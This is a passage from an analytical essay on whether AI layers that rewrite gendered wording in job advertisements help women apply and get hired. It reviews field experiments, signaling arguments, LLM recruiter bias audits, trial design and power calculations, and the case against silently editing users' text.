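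The main analysis covers 2,201 advertisements and 104,680 applications. Women made up 14.6% of applicants to the average unedited advertisement. Editing changed their share by −0.001, or −0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.0069. The 95% confidence interval is

−0.001 ± 1.96 × 0.0069 = −0.0145 to 0.0125,

which runs from a loss of 1.45 points to a gain of 1.25. This is slightly wider than the limit of 1.2 points that Del Carpio and Fujiwara give. It rules out an average gain like the 4 points at the investment firm, but not a gain of one point, the top of the range that seems reasonable for coded words.

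The interval is narrow partly because many of the edits changed little. Even without editing, 43.5% of advertisements had no gendered words in the title, job description or requirements, and editing raised this to about 85%. For the advertisements that became gender-neutral in those parts because of the experiment, Del Carpio and Fujiwara estimate an effect of −0.2 points with a standard error of 1.7. The interval for this estimate runs from about −3.5 to 3.2 points, so the experiment measures the effect on these advertisements much less precisely.

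### Advertisements with few edited neighbors

Any gain from editing an advertisement could depend on the other advertisements on the page, which the average would not show. Most job seekers on Get on Board search for a job title and see similar titles, newest first. Del Carpio and Fujiwara therefore sorted titles into 16 groups, such as designers, and counted two advertisements as neighbors if they were in the same group and appeared within three days of each other. For example, if a designer advertisement appeared on May 25 and the board edited three of the seven other designer advertisements from May 22 to 28, the share of edited neighbors was 43%.

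That share is random and unrelated to the job, the company or the advertisement's own coin toss, because each neighbor had its own toss. But the number of neighbors is not random, and extreme shares are more common when an advertisement has few neighbors. An advertisement with seven neighbors had a 22.7% chance of landing in the quarter with the highest shares, compared with 14.5% for one with eight. Del Carpio and Fujiwara adjusted for these chances.

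The table shows the effect of editing an advertisement on women's share of its applicants, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group of advertisements | Neighbors edited, on average | Effect of editing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the lowest shares | About 20% | +3.7 | 0.8 to 6.6 |
| Middle half | About 50% | −1.6 | −3.4 to 0.2 |
| Quarter with the highest shares | About 80% | −0.9 | −3.4 to 1.6 |

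Weighting the three effects by group size gives the overall result: 0.25 × 3.7 − 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.9 = −0.1. The effect in the lowest quarter differs significantly from those in both other groups. Many of the partial replications of the 2011 studies lacked this comparison.

In the lowest quarter, women's applications rose by roughly 20% and men's fell by about 7%, though neither change was statistically significant. Women's share of hires rose by about 13 percentage points, but only 508 advertisements had hiring data, and this result was also not significant at the usual level.

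Editing might only have moved women's applications from unedited advertisements nearby, in which case editing every advertisement would achieve nothing. But unedited advertisements with many edited neighbors didn't attract a lower share of women than those with few, so Del Carpio and Fujiwara think most of the extra applications were new.

None of these effects directly answers the operator's question, because each compares edited with unedited advertisements in similar surroundings. An operator who edits everything changes the surroundings as well. The nearest comparison in the experiment is between edited advertisements in the highest quarter and unedited ones in the lowest. Combining the published estimates gives

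3.7 − 4.6 + 0.2 = −0.7 points.

Here 3.7 is the effect of editing in the lowest quarter, 4.6 is how much smaller that effect is in the highest quarter, and 0.2 is the difference between unedited advertisements in the two quarters. The experiment provides no sign that mass editing helps, but the standard error is probably about 1.4 points, so a modest gain of up to about 2 points would still fit the data.

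### A pattern found late

The neighbor result deserves some caution because the researchers don't appear to have planned for it. Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2020) publicly registered the trial as *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, expecting 500 to 1,000 advertisements. They planned to compare averages and mentioned possible differences by sector or region, but not by neighbors. In the first version of the paper, which has the same title, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) also found no substantial average effect, but they reported a gain for in-person jobs in fields with many women, such as design and digital marketing. They presented spillovers as the main finding in the January 2025 revision, reporting a gain of 3.9 points for advertisements with few edited neighbors. In the 2026 version, the effect does not clearly differ between remote and in-person jobs.

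Two checks make it somewhat less likely that the pattern arose by chance. The pattern disappeared, as it should, when Del Carpio and Fujiwara used advertisements posted about a month later as the "neighbors", which applicants could not have seen on the same page. It also faded as they widened the window of days. But when they defined neighbors by the board's 12 browsing categories instead of job titles, the gain in the lowest quarter fell to 2.6 points, with a p-value of 0.16. The average effect is null in every version, so that result is solid. The neighbor pattern is a plausible explanation for it, but needs to be tested again.

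### What women inferred from the wording

Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2022) registered a second experiment, a survey, to find out why the wording might matter. They recruited 546 graduates of Laboratoria, a non-profit that trains Latin American women for technology jobs. Each woman read two fictitious advertisements, one with masculine forms and one with gender-fair forms, in random order. She rated both from 0 to 10 on several statements, knowing that the answers would help Laboratoria choose which jobs to recommend. The survey never mentioned gendered language.

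The table shows how much gender-fair wording raised the ratings.

| Statement | Both advertisements | First one read | Second one read |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would apply if qualified | +0.50 | −0.27 | +1.28 |
| The company would be a good employer | +0.56 | −0.06 | +1.19 |
| The company has an inclusive culture | +1.27 | +0.49 | +2.07 |
| The company wants someone like me | +0.72 | +0.64 | +0.80 |
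| I have the required qualifications | +0.16 | +0.03 | +0.30 |

The women evidently drew conclusions about the employer, and they also thought that more women worked there. But the effect on their willingness to apply came entirely from the second advertisement, which they read just after one with the other kind of wording. For the first advertisement, the interval for the effect on willingness to apply runs from about −0.8 to 0.3, which includes zero. *What Job Would You Apply To?* made the contrast plainer by putting advertisements side by side, and inclusive endings raised the chance that people chose an advertisement by 43 percentage points. If every advertisement used the same forms, readers would see no such contrast.

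A contrast can also reveal what a survey is about. A woman who notices that "desarrollador" has become "desarrollador/a" might give the answer she thinks the researchers want. Del Carpio and Fujiwara reply that someone trying to please them would also have rated her own qualifications higher, and they found no significant effect on that rating. But when they compared each woman's two answers, that rating did rise significantly, by 0.18 points, which weakens their argument.

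They also randomly added a diversity statement to some advertisements. The statement raised ratings of the company's inclusiveness by about one point but had almost no effect on willingness to apply. Diversity statements are common on Get on Board, so this may be roughly what happens to a signal after many employers adopt it.

### Why a signal fades

Del Carpio and Fujiwara explain both experiments by signaling. A reader can't observe whether an employer is inclusive, so she infers it from wording that inclusive employers use more often than others do. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference:

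P(inclusive | gender-fair) = P(gender-fair | inclusive) × P(inclusive) / P(gender-fair).

Suppose that 20 of 100 employers are inclusive. Ten of those 20 choose gender-fair wording, and so do 4 of the other 80. Inclusive employers wrote 10 of the 14 gender-fair advertisements, so the probability that a gender-fair advertisement comes from an inclusive employer is about 71%. For an advertisement with masculine wording, the probability is 10 in 86, or about 12%.

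A rewriting layer edits a randomly chosen half of those 86. Five of the 43 edited advertisements come from inclusive employers and 38 from others. There are now 57 gender-fair advertisements, 15 of them from inclusive employers.

| Masculine advertisements that the layer edits | Gender-fair advertisements | Chance that a gender-fair one is from an inclusive employer | Same chance for a masculine one |
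|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 71% | 12% |
| Half | 57 | 26% | 12% |
| All | 100 | 20% | None left |

Without the rewriting layer, an employer who switches to gender-fair wording raises a reader's estimate of the chance that the employer is inclusive by about 60 percentage points. When the layer edits half of the masculine advertisements, switching raises the estimate by only 15 points. When it edits all of them, readers can't use the wording to tell which employers are inclusive, so their estimate for any employer stays at the base rate of 20 in 100.

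The average estimate across all 100 employers is 20% in every row, so editing can raise the estimate for some employers only by lowering it for others. It rises a little for the 86 employers that used masculine wording and falls a lot for the 14 that chose gender-fair wording. Ten of those 14 are inclusive and lose a truthful way to stand out, and women lose useful information.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara conclude that if signaling is the whole explanation, requiring gender-fair wording everywhere would have no effect. That goes slightly too far, because applications need not rise and fall in proportion to women's beliefs about employers. If women applied only to employers they thought were probably inclusive, editing every advertisement would disqualify all 14 that had met that standard. If they avoided only employers they thought less than 15% likely to be inclusive, editing every advertisement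 would make the other 86 acceptable.

The example also assumes that readers know how common the wording is. Job seekers on Get on Board didn't know about the experiment and could judge only from what they saw. The share of neighboring ads that were edited could matter only if job seekers had weak expectations about wording or considered each page of results by itself.

### Wording that the employer did not choose

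How much an advertisement's wording reveals about an employer's values depends on who chose the words. Gorny and colleagues also asked the people with hiring experience in their survey to choose between job titles. Support for gender equality predicted the choice of a gender-fair title more strongly than strategic beliefs about its effects did. This link makes it reasonable to infer an employer's values from its wording. A layer that applies one rule to every employer removes the link, since an employer with no interest in equality gets the same text as one that cares a great deal.

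When Get on Board's staff edited a company's first advertisement, that company was no more likely than others to use gender-fair wording in later ones.

Readers who don't know about the layer may keep treating its wording as the employer's choice. In the example, they would still believe the original 71% after the layer has edited half of the masculine advertisements, when the true figure is 26%. The layer might then attract more women for a while, but only by misleading them about where they would work. Readers who do know about the layer should discount the wording, even when an employer chose it sincerely. No experiment appears to have tested how job seekers respond when they learn that a machine chose the words.

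### When editing everything could still work

Wording might also affect readers even if they learn nothing about the employer from it. A masculine form may bring a man to mind, for instance, and a form that includes women may make it easier for a woman to picture herself in the job. This effect need not depend on other advertisements, so it could persist even if every advertisement were rewritten.

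The best example comes from outside hiring. According to Del Carpio and Fujiwara, Cohen and colleagues studied the introduction of gender-neutral language in Israel's college entrance exam. Women's scores on quantitative questions rose, while their verbal scores and men's scores did not change. Signaling of the kind described here can't easily explain the result, because test takers had no employer to judge. But solving a problem under time pressure is very different from deciding where to apply.

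The job board results fit signaling better than a purely psychological effect, which gives no obvious reason for the gain to vanish when neighboring advertisements change too. A psychological effect could still explain them, though, because readers may have to notice a form before it affects them, and may notice it most when it is unusual.

The bans on explicit gender requests in China and Austria suggest that market-wide changes can work. After the bans, women's share of applicants or hires rose in the jobs that had asked for men. Del Carpio and Fujiwara note that only 12.5% of the Chinese advertisements and 20% of the Austrian ones had requested men, so a request stood out, and removing it made those employers look like the majority. In the worked example, employers with masculine wording benefit in the same way when the layer edits every advertisement. Their gain per advertisement could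 be much larger if they were a small minority with a very bad reputation.

A similar argument might apply to coded words. If a few advertisements are so aggressive that they stand out, toning them down could help even if a rewriting layer did it everywhere. Replacing "competitive" in typical advertisements is less promising, because those advertisements don't stand out.

### From Spanish grammar to coded words

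Effects often shrink when a trial becomes a general policy, and the job board experiment suggests one way this could happen with rewritten advertisements. The experiment does not show that the effects of changing coded words would shrink, because it changed grammatical forms, which are easier to notice. No trial described here has measured whether the effects of coded words depend on neighboring advertisements.

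Gaucher and colleagues proposed that coded words affect a job's appeal by changing whether readers feel they would belong there. This explanation also involves an inference about the employer. If it is right, readers should learn less about an employer from the absence of coded words once they are gone from every employer's advertisements.

The setting was also unusual. Women hold only about 7% of technology jobs in the region, and the experiment ran for seven months at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The response might differ in fields that women can enter more easily. The experiment also never created a fully edited market, because only 2.7% of the edited advertisements had only edited neighbors.

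Seven months was also too short to reveal slow changes. Del Carpio and Fujiwara suggest that inclusive language might eventually persuade more women to train for technology jobs, but this might require most employers to adopt it. No direct evidence yet supports premise 4 for coded words, and the closest experiment gives some reason to doubt it. A better test would assign each job category or city a different share of advertisements to be edited, from none to all, and compare the total number of women who apply in each.

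## Which outcomes should be measured

Most studies of wording in job advertisements measure no outcome later than the application. But Premise 5 is that the gain from rewriting extends to hiring, and that any harm from rewriting is too small to cancel it. If the employer in the salesperson example gets two more applications from women and rejects both, the edit has achieved very little. If she hires one of them, who leaves after a month because nobody told her that the sales staff compete for commission, the edit has left both of them worse off.

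### From word score to retention

A rewrite first changes the advertisement's word score. It can change who does the job only if some women then find the job more appealing, click on the advertisement, apply, get an interview, accept an offer and stay. The table shows which of the studies described so far measured each step.

| Step | Coded words | Gendered grammar or explicit requests |
|---|---|---|
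| Word score | Borchers and colleagues; Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues | None |
| Appeal or intention | Gaucher and colleagues; Hentschel and colleagues; He and Kang | Del Carpio and Fujiwara |
| Click | None | Gorny and colleagues |
| Application or inquiry | Castilla and Rho; He and Kang | Kuhn and Shen; Gorny and colleagues; Del Carpio and Fujiwara |
| Interview or call-back | None | Kuhn and Shen |
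| Hire | None | Card and colleagues; Del Carpio and Fujiwara, for 508 advertisements |
| Retention | None | None |

The evidence on coded words doesn't go beyond applications, except for the indirect workforce comparison by Hu, Denier and colleagues, so none of it directly supports premise 5.

An increase in women's share of applicants may not produce an equal increase in their share of hires. Suppose women's share of applicants rises from 30% to 31%. If the extra women are as suitable as the other applicants and the employer ignores gender, women's share of hires should also rise by one percentage point. The increase will be smaller if the edit mainly attracts women who would turn the job down once they knew more about it, or if the employer prefers men. It could be larger if the old wording was deterring the strongest female candidates.

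### When a stand-in can be trusted

Researchers often measure an early step because the later ones are slow and expensive to observe. In medicine, a surrogate outcome is a measurement that substitutes for how patients feel, function or survive. Researchers expect it to predict a treatment's benefit or harm (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision-making*). *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives blood pressure as a well-established surrogate. But it also cites an analysis of 626 randomized trials, of which 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

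A trial of heart drugs showed how badly a plausible surrogate can mislead. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

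Encainide or flecainide had improved the surrogate in every one of these patients before the comparison began. But over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking either drug died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial.

Extra heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way, which counting beats could not reveal. The stakes are much lower in a job advertisement, but the same mistake is possible. Advertisements with more masculine words may attract fewer women, but deleting those words may also change something else that matters to applicants, such as how clearly the text describes the job.

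Weir and Taylor describe a criterion for a valid surrogate that the statistician Prentice proposed in 1989. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it has to capture everything that the treatment does to that outcome. Prentice wrote the second condition for the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time. For a simple yes-or-no outcome it becomes

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. In words, once we know a person's value on the surrogate, learning which treatment she received tells us nothing more about her outcome. CAST's surrogate failed this test. If extra beats had captured everything the drugs did, the patients with fewer of them should have died less often.

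For a rewritten advertisement, S might be job appeal and T applying. Suppose that rewriting raises the number of women who find the job appealing from 50 to 60 in every 100, and that only these women consider applying. If 40% of them apply in both cases, applications rise from 20 to 24. But suppose the rewrite also leaves out how the job pays, and only 30% of the interested women apply as a result. Applications then fall from 20 to 18 despite the increase in appeal, because the appeal rating didn't measure the effect of the omission.

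The criterion is hard to check within one trial, for much the same reason that Simonsohn gives against mediation analysis. Many statisticians therefore compare several trials. They estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome in each trial, then see how well the first effect predicts the second. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually pass when researchers compare individual patients, but pass less often when they compare treatment effects. It cites Fleming and DeMets's point that a measure can correlate with the true outcome without being a valid surrogate for it.

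There appears to be no such set of trials for coded words. Studies of gendered grammar offer a few comparisons, with conflicting results. In the German trial, clicks and applications from women both rose in business and management. In Latin America, gender-fair wording raised women's stated willingness to apply in a survey but did not change their average share of applicants on the job board.

### More posts and applications, but no more hires

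In an experiment on AI-written job posts, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) followed employers through several steps. The experiment covered 181,962 employers in an online labor market for remote work such as programming or data entry. Between June 7 and July 20, 2023, the platform randomly offered some first-time employers an AI-written first draft, and about 75% of them accepted. Those who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and a language model wrote a post that they could edit.

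| Outcome | No AI offer | AI offer |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who posted a job | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| Applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Interviews per post with at least one application | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| Posts that led to a hire | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Employers who hired someone | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The last row is the product of two others. About 4.8% of employers posted a job and hired someone, both without the offer (0.248 × 0.192) and with it (0.304 × 0.157). The estimated difference was 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.2. A platform that measured only posts or applications would have judged the tool a success.

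The drop from 19.2% to 15.7% is about 18%, but this does not necessarily mean that an AI draft made a given post 18% less likely to succeed, because the offer also changed who posted. It led some employers to post who would otherwise have given up, and some of them may never have been serious about hiring. Random assignment makes the two full groups of employers comparable, and the number of hires did not differ between them. So either the additional posts led to almost no hires, or the AI drafts made some of the other posts worse.

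Wiles and Horton think both happened. Employers who were offered the AI interviewed fewer applicants, which suggests they were less interested in hiring. Their posts also became more alike. The average similarity between posts rose from 0.753 to 0.767 on a scale where 1 means identical, an increase of about a tenth of the distance between the most unusual post and the most typical one. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives the example of a programming job in which an employer might have asked for four years of experience and knowledge of Python and Julia, whereas the AI draft would ask for an "experienced go-getter" with a background in software engineering.

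A later version of the work, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), reports a 19% increase in posting and a 44% saving in writing time. It estimates that job seekers lost six times as much per post as employers gained by saving time. According to MIT Sloan, the newer figure for the drop in hires per post is 15%. Job seekers had also used the length of a post to judge whether an employer was serious, but they could no longer do so because the AI drafts were all about equally long.

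The experiment did not test gendered wording, and replacing a few words changes a post much less than drafting all of it. However, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, found that help with résumés raised job seekers' chance of being hired by 8%. Since one kind of writing help led to more hires and another did not, an operator can't assume that more applications will mean more hires.

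### Better words, but a less likable candidate

In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) tested whether a change in vocabulary affected a hypothetical hiring decision. They asked 672 people to assess two applicants for an entry-level financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John", whose résumés showed matching qualifications. Participants wrote about 150 words on each applicant with a tool that suggested short phrases. The tool always suggested neutral phrases for John. For Jennifer, the researchers randomly set it to suggest neutral phrases, stereotypically feminine ones such as "warm and friendly", or stereotypically masculine ones such as "courageous and decisive".

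| Outcome | Neutral phrases | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy working with Jennifer more | 149 | 158 | 126 |
| Participants who would hire Jennifer | 41% | 39% | 44% |
| Jennifer's average salary offer | $64,132 | $64,174 | $64,446 |
| John's average salary offer | $65,116 | $64,845 | $64,802 |

Each group had a little over 220 people. The masculine phrases clearly raised the share of words about competence in the text about Jennifer, by 3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues summarize the later effects as higher ratings of her competence, more trust in her as a leader and better pay, but their detailed results are weaker than that. Compared with neutral phrases, the masculine ones raised her rating for technical skill by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = .093). Ratings of her leadership,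 experience and confidence did not change significantly either. More people trusted her to lead a difficult project in the group with masculine phrases than in the group with feminine phrases (98 against 75), but not reliably more than in the neutral group.

John's average salary offer was $984 higher than Jennifer's with neutral phrases and $356 higher with masculine ones. Liu and colleagues describe the gap as eliminated because $356 was not significantly different from zero. But the $628 narrowing might be chance, since its 95% interval, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about −$250 to $1,500. John's average offer fell by $314 and Jennifer's rose by the same amount, so half of the narrowing came from John being offered less.

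The harm was easier to detect than the benefit. With masculine phrases, fewer people said they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John (p = .038 compared with neutral phrases), and her ratings fell by 0.39 points for warmth and 0.30 for friendliness. Psychologists call this kind of penalty for breaking gender expectations "backlash". The proportion who would hire her did not change significantly, but the groups were too small to rule out a change of several percentage points in either direction.

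Liu and colleagues changed descriptions of applicants rather than jobs, and nobody was actually hired. Still, their study shows what a word score would leave out. Their tool changed the vocabulary as intended, but its effect on the hiring choice remained uncertain and people liked the applicant less.

### When a machine reads the advertisement

Job sites now use language models to recommend vacancies, and some employers use them to shortlist applicants. The September 2026 audit *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that small models acting as recruiters scored women lower on agentic advertisements than on communal ones. The models matched jobs to a candidate, as a job site's recommendation feed does. A low score in such a feed could mean that a woman never sees the advertisement, and a study of how women rate advertisements would miss this effect.

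The same scores look different when women are compared with men instead of one kind of advertisement with the other.

| Advertisements | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

The models treated women and men almost alike on agentic advertisements. The gap was larger on communal advertisements and favored women, so an operator who wanted equal treatment might worry more about those. The audit included no neutral advertisements, so it can't show whether agentic wording hurts women or communal wording helps them.

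Each average also combines 120 scores but fewer than 120 independent observations, because the same six models scored the same 20 advertisements. The paper tested the effect of wording separately for women and men, but did not test whether the two effects differed. The prompt gave the candidate's gender and stated that no other background was available. A model given only gender will probably rely on it more than a model given a full résumé. The paper acknowledges that sparse profiles are likely to exaggerate the effects, and that larger models may behave differently.

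In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job site and asked several open models which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. Ministral chose the woman in 1.4% of cases, Llama-3.1 in 41.0% and Gemma in 87.3%. Llama-3.1's rate also changed with its instructions, falling to 11% when it was prompted to be disagreeable and exceeding 95% when it was prompted to be open to new experience.

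Individual words in the advertisements accounted for nearly half of the variation in Llama-3.1's probability of recommending the woman. Mentions of aggression and supervision favored the man, while mentions of empathy favored the woman. But the model may be reacting to the occupation, since an advertisement that mentions coding, for example, is usually for a programmer. To find out whether an edit helps, researchers would have to give the model the original and the rewritten version of the same advertisement.

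It is unclear whether models generally put women at a disadvantage. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier audits and finds that many models score women higher than men. It suggests that the direction of the bias depends partly on the task and the language of the job description.

If a model reacts to coded words, the operator can correct the model's decisions instead of rewriting the advertisements. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, for example, adjusted each model's cut-off until it chose women half of the time. The models still tended to recommend women and men for different occupations, with a dissimilarity index of 21% to 38%. This index is the share of one gender's recommendations that would have to move to other occupations for the two distributions to match.

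An operator can run such tests before involving any job seekers, but should vary gender and wording separately. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the women's résumés contain communal descriptions and the men's contain agentic ones, so the basic comparison mixes gender with wording, and the researchers needed an additional test to separate them. The results apply only to the model tested, so a platform that changes its model would have to repeat the tests.

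### A trial for the rewriting layer

None of these experiments tested a rewriting layer on real applicants and followed them into the job. A trial that did would begin with advertisements employers had produced with an AI system, since the layer would edit those. After employers agreed to take part, a computer would randomly assign each advertisement to keep its text or to have its masculine-coded words replaced with neutral ones.

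A third version that changes about as many words as the neutral rewrite but keeps the gender-coded ones would also be useful. AI editing can make a text smoother or more generic, and either change might affect applications. If both rewrites had the same effect, gendered wording would not be the reason.

To measure spillovers as well, the researchers should divide the job site into markets, such as nurses in Leeds or programmers in Toronto. They would randomly assign each market a share of advertisements to edit (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then choose which advertisements to edit at random. Comparing edited with unedited advertisements in the same market would measure the benefit to a single employer. The operator needs to know the benefit of editing every advertisement, which the researchers would measure by comparing fully edited markets with unedited ones.

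The researchers should register one primary outcome before the trial starts. Women's share of applicants is the usual choice, but it can rise because men stop applying, and it includes people who have no chance of getting the job. Women's share of the applicants who meet the employer's requirements would be better, if the employer lists those requirements before the ad is edited. The researchers should also report the numbers of qualified women and men. Applicants could state their gender on a separate form, so that nobody has to guess it from first names.

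The researchers should also decide in advance on the smallest effect worth having. One percentage point is a reasonable choice, as it is at the top of the range that seems plausible for an ordinary advertisement. If each advertisement attracts 50 suitable applicants and that number stays the same, a one-point increase in women's share means one more woman for every two advertisements. If the layer achieves less than that, the effort and the risk of errors are hard to justify.

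### How many applicants the trial needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a share p₁ to a share p₂, the number of applicants needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 30% to 31%,

n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2139) / 0.0001 ≈ 33,000.

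This assumes that applicants are independent of one another, which they aren't. An advertisement for a warehouse job and one for a receptionist attract different people whatever their wording, so 50 applicants to one advertisement carry less information than 50 applicants to 50 advertisements. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation that lies between advertisements. With m applicants per advertisement, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 50 and ρ is 0.05, the factor is

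1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45,

and the trial needs about 115,000 applicants for each version. The table gives the numbers for larger effects too.

| Rise in women's share | Applicants per version if independent | Applicants per version with ρ = 0.05 | Advertisements per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 31% | 33,000 | 115,000 | 2,300 |
| 30% to 32% | 8,400 | 29,000 | 580 |
| 30% to 34% | 2,100 | 7,300 | 150 |

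A correlation of 0.05 means that women's underlying share varies between advertisements with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The share surely varies more across all occupations. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need about 360,000 applicants per version. The researchers can avoid most of this increase by randomizing within occupations, so that they compare nursing advertisements with other nursing advertisements, and accounting for occupation in the analysis.

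A trial of this size would be informative even if rewriting did nothing. The 95% interval would extend about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate, so if the estimate were zero, the researchers could rule out a gain of one point and conclude that the layer isn't worth having for its effect on applications. The small experiments on coded words could not rule out a gain of that size.

Comparing whole markets is harder. Suppose women's share of applicants varies across markets with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the edits, even after researchers adjust for each market's earlier share. To detect a one-point difference, they would need about 140 fully edited markets and 140 unedited ones, however many people applied in each. A job board for technology workers would cover too few markets, but a general job site that operates in many cities could cover enough.

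Measuring the effect on hires requires more advertisements, because most advertisements lead to one hire at most. Detecting a rise from 30% to 31% in women's share of hires would take about 33,000 filled jobs for each version, or 66,000 in all. That is less than 1% of the 7.5 million jobs for which employers used Indeed's generator in a year. A company large enough to impose a rewriting layer on a whole market could therefore probably run such a trial, although it would have to ask employers whom they hired. A trial with 2,300 filled jobs per version would estimate the effect on women's share of hires only to within about 2.6 percentage points either way, which is enough to reveal a serious loss but not to confirm a one-point gain.

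### Counting the harms

The first harm to look for is a less accurate advertisement. Before any edit, each employer could list basic facts about the job, including pay, hours, commission and required skills. Reviewers who don't know which version they are reading would then check the advertisement against the list. Even a low error rate can matter when the benefit is small. If each advertisement drew 50 applicants and 2% of rewrites misstated something important, an average of one person per advertisement would apply because of a false description, while the one-point gain would add an average of only half a woman per advertisement.

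The trial should also record whether employers get fewer suitable applicants in total. General measures of applicant quality may not show this. On the platform that Wiles and Horton studied, the AI offer did not lead to less experienced applicants, but they seemed to fit the particular job less well. Better measures are therefore how many applicants meet the stated requirements and how many the employer interviews.

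Employers' own corrections are a third source of evidence. The researchers could show the edits to a random group of employers and count how often they restore the original word. Frequent reversals of "motivated" to "competitive" would strongly suggest that the layer is removing facts. But few reversals would not show that the edits are accurate, because people tend to accept what a machine gives them. When employers used the AI drafts, their published posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to the drafts, where 1 means identical. Liu and colleagues' participants edited only about 12% of the phrases they had accepted for Jennifer. So reviewers would still have to check a random sample of the edits that nobody reversed.

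Some harms appear only after hiring, so counting applications would miss them. A saleswoman who applied, was hired and then quit over the commission scheme would still count as a success. Researchers could ask new employees after three months whether the job matched the advertisement, and compare how many people hired under each version had left after six months.

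## Whether the user may be left untold

Suppose a trial found that rewriting raises women's share of applicants by one percentage point and does no measurable harm. The operator would then have a good reason to offer the edit. Premise 6 also allows the operator to make the edit without telling the user. But a disclosed edit changes the same words, so secrecy adds a benefit only if employers would reverse some of the changes when they saw them.

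If full rewriting raises women's share of applicants by g percentage points and employers reverse a share r of the edits, disclosure reduces this gain by about r × g points. If g is one point, the top of the plausible range for an ordinary advertisement, and employers reverse half of the edits, the loss is half a point, or one woman in a pool of 200 applicants. Even this probably overstates the loss, because some reversals would restore words that described the job correctly.

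### Arguments for silence

Users can be told about changes to gendered wording in a short list. A 300-word advertisement for a male-dominated job contains about three masculine words on average, so the list would take up three lines below the text. When the Latin American job board notified companies of each edit, almost none withdrew. Notices may still annoy some employers, and people who see too many warnings stop reading them. These objections are stronger for a layer that enforces dozens of rules, though such a layer could group its notices and leave out spelling corrections.

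Another argument for silent edits is that people reject corrections when they are labeled as corrections. An employer might accept "motivated" in place of "competitive" but object if software tells her that "competitive" is biased. Psychologists call this resistance to pressure reactance, and some employers would surely show it. However, people who used AI writing suggestions in hiring experiments mostly kept what the software gave them, so widespread refusal seems unlikely. Some refusals would also be correct, and a silent edit prevents those as well as the ones made out of irritation.

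Anthropic gave a better argument in June 2026, when it explained why it had hidden one of the safeguards in its Claude Fable 5 model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". By then Anthropic had decided that this was the wrong tradeoff, but the reasoning is sound for some threats, such as fraud, where a fraudster who learns which phrase the software flagged will reword it.

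The employer, though, is entitled to call a job competitive and is not trying to get around a safeguard. She can type the word back in if she notices that the system has removed it. Keeping the change secret would help the operator only by making the employer less likely to notice.

### What the employer loses

An employer publishes the advertisement under her own name and has to answer for it. A new saleswoman who feels misled about the job will complain to the employer, who may not know that software removed part of the description. Employers should proofread whatever they publish, but a missing word is much harder to notice than a wrong one, and an employer who asked for a "competitive" salesperson has reason to assume that the draft reflects her request.

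The user is also best placed to catch a mistake. The rewriting layer can detect the word "competitive", but it usually has no information about how the sales team works. Showing her the change is therefore a very easy way to check its accuracy, and silent rewriting removes that check.

Not telling users also keeps them from reporting failures. Suppose a layer rewrites a million advertisements and misdescribes the job in 2% of them, or 20,000. If one in 20 of the affected employers reported the error, the operator would receive 1,000 reports, enough to find the faulty rule. Employers who didn't know about the layer would send hardly any, and those who noticed an odd word would probably blame the language model.

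Users can't easily guess the cause of a hidden change. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that its safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The user sees a notice and can report a mistaken block, and Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its safeguards. Without the notice, the user would get a worse answer with no explanation.

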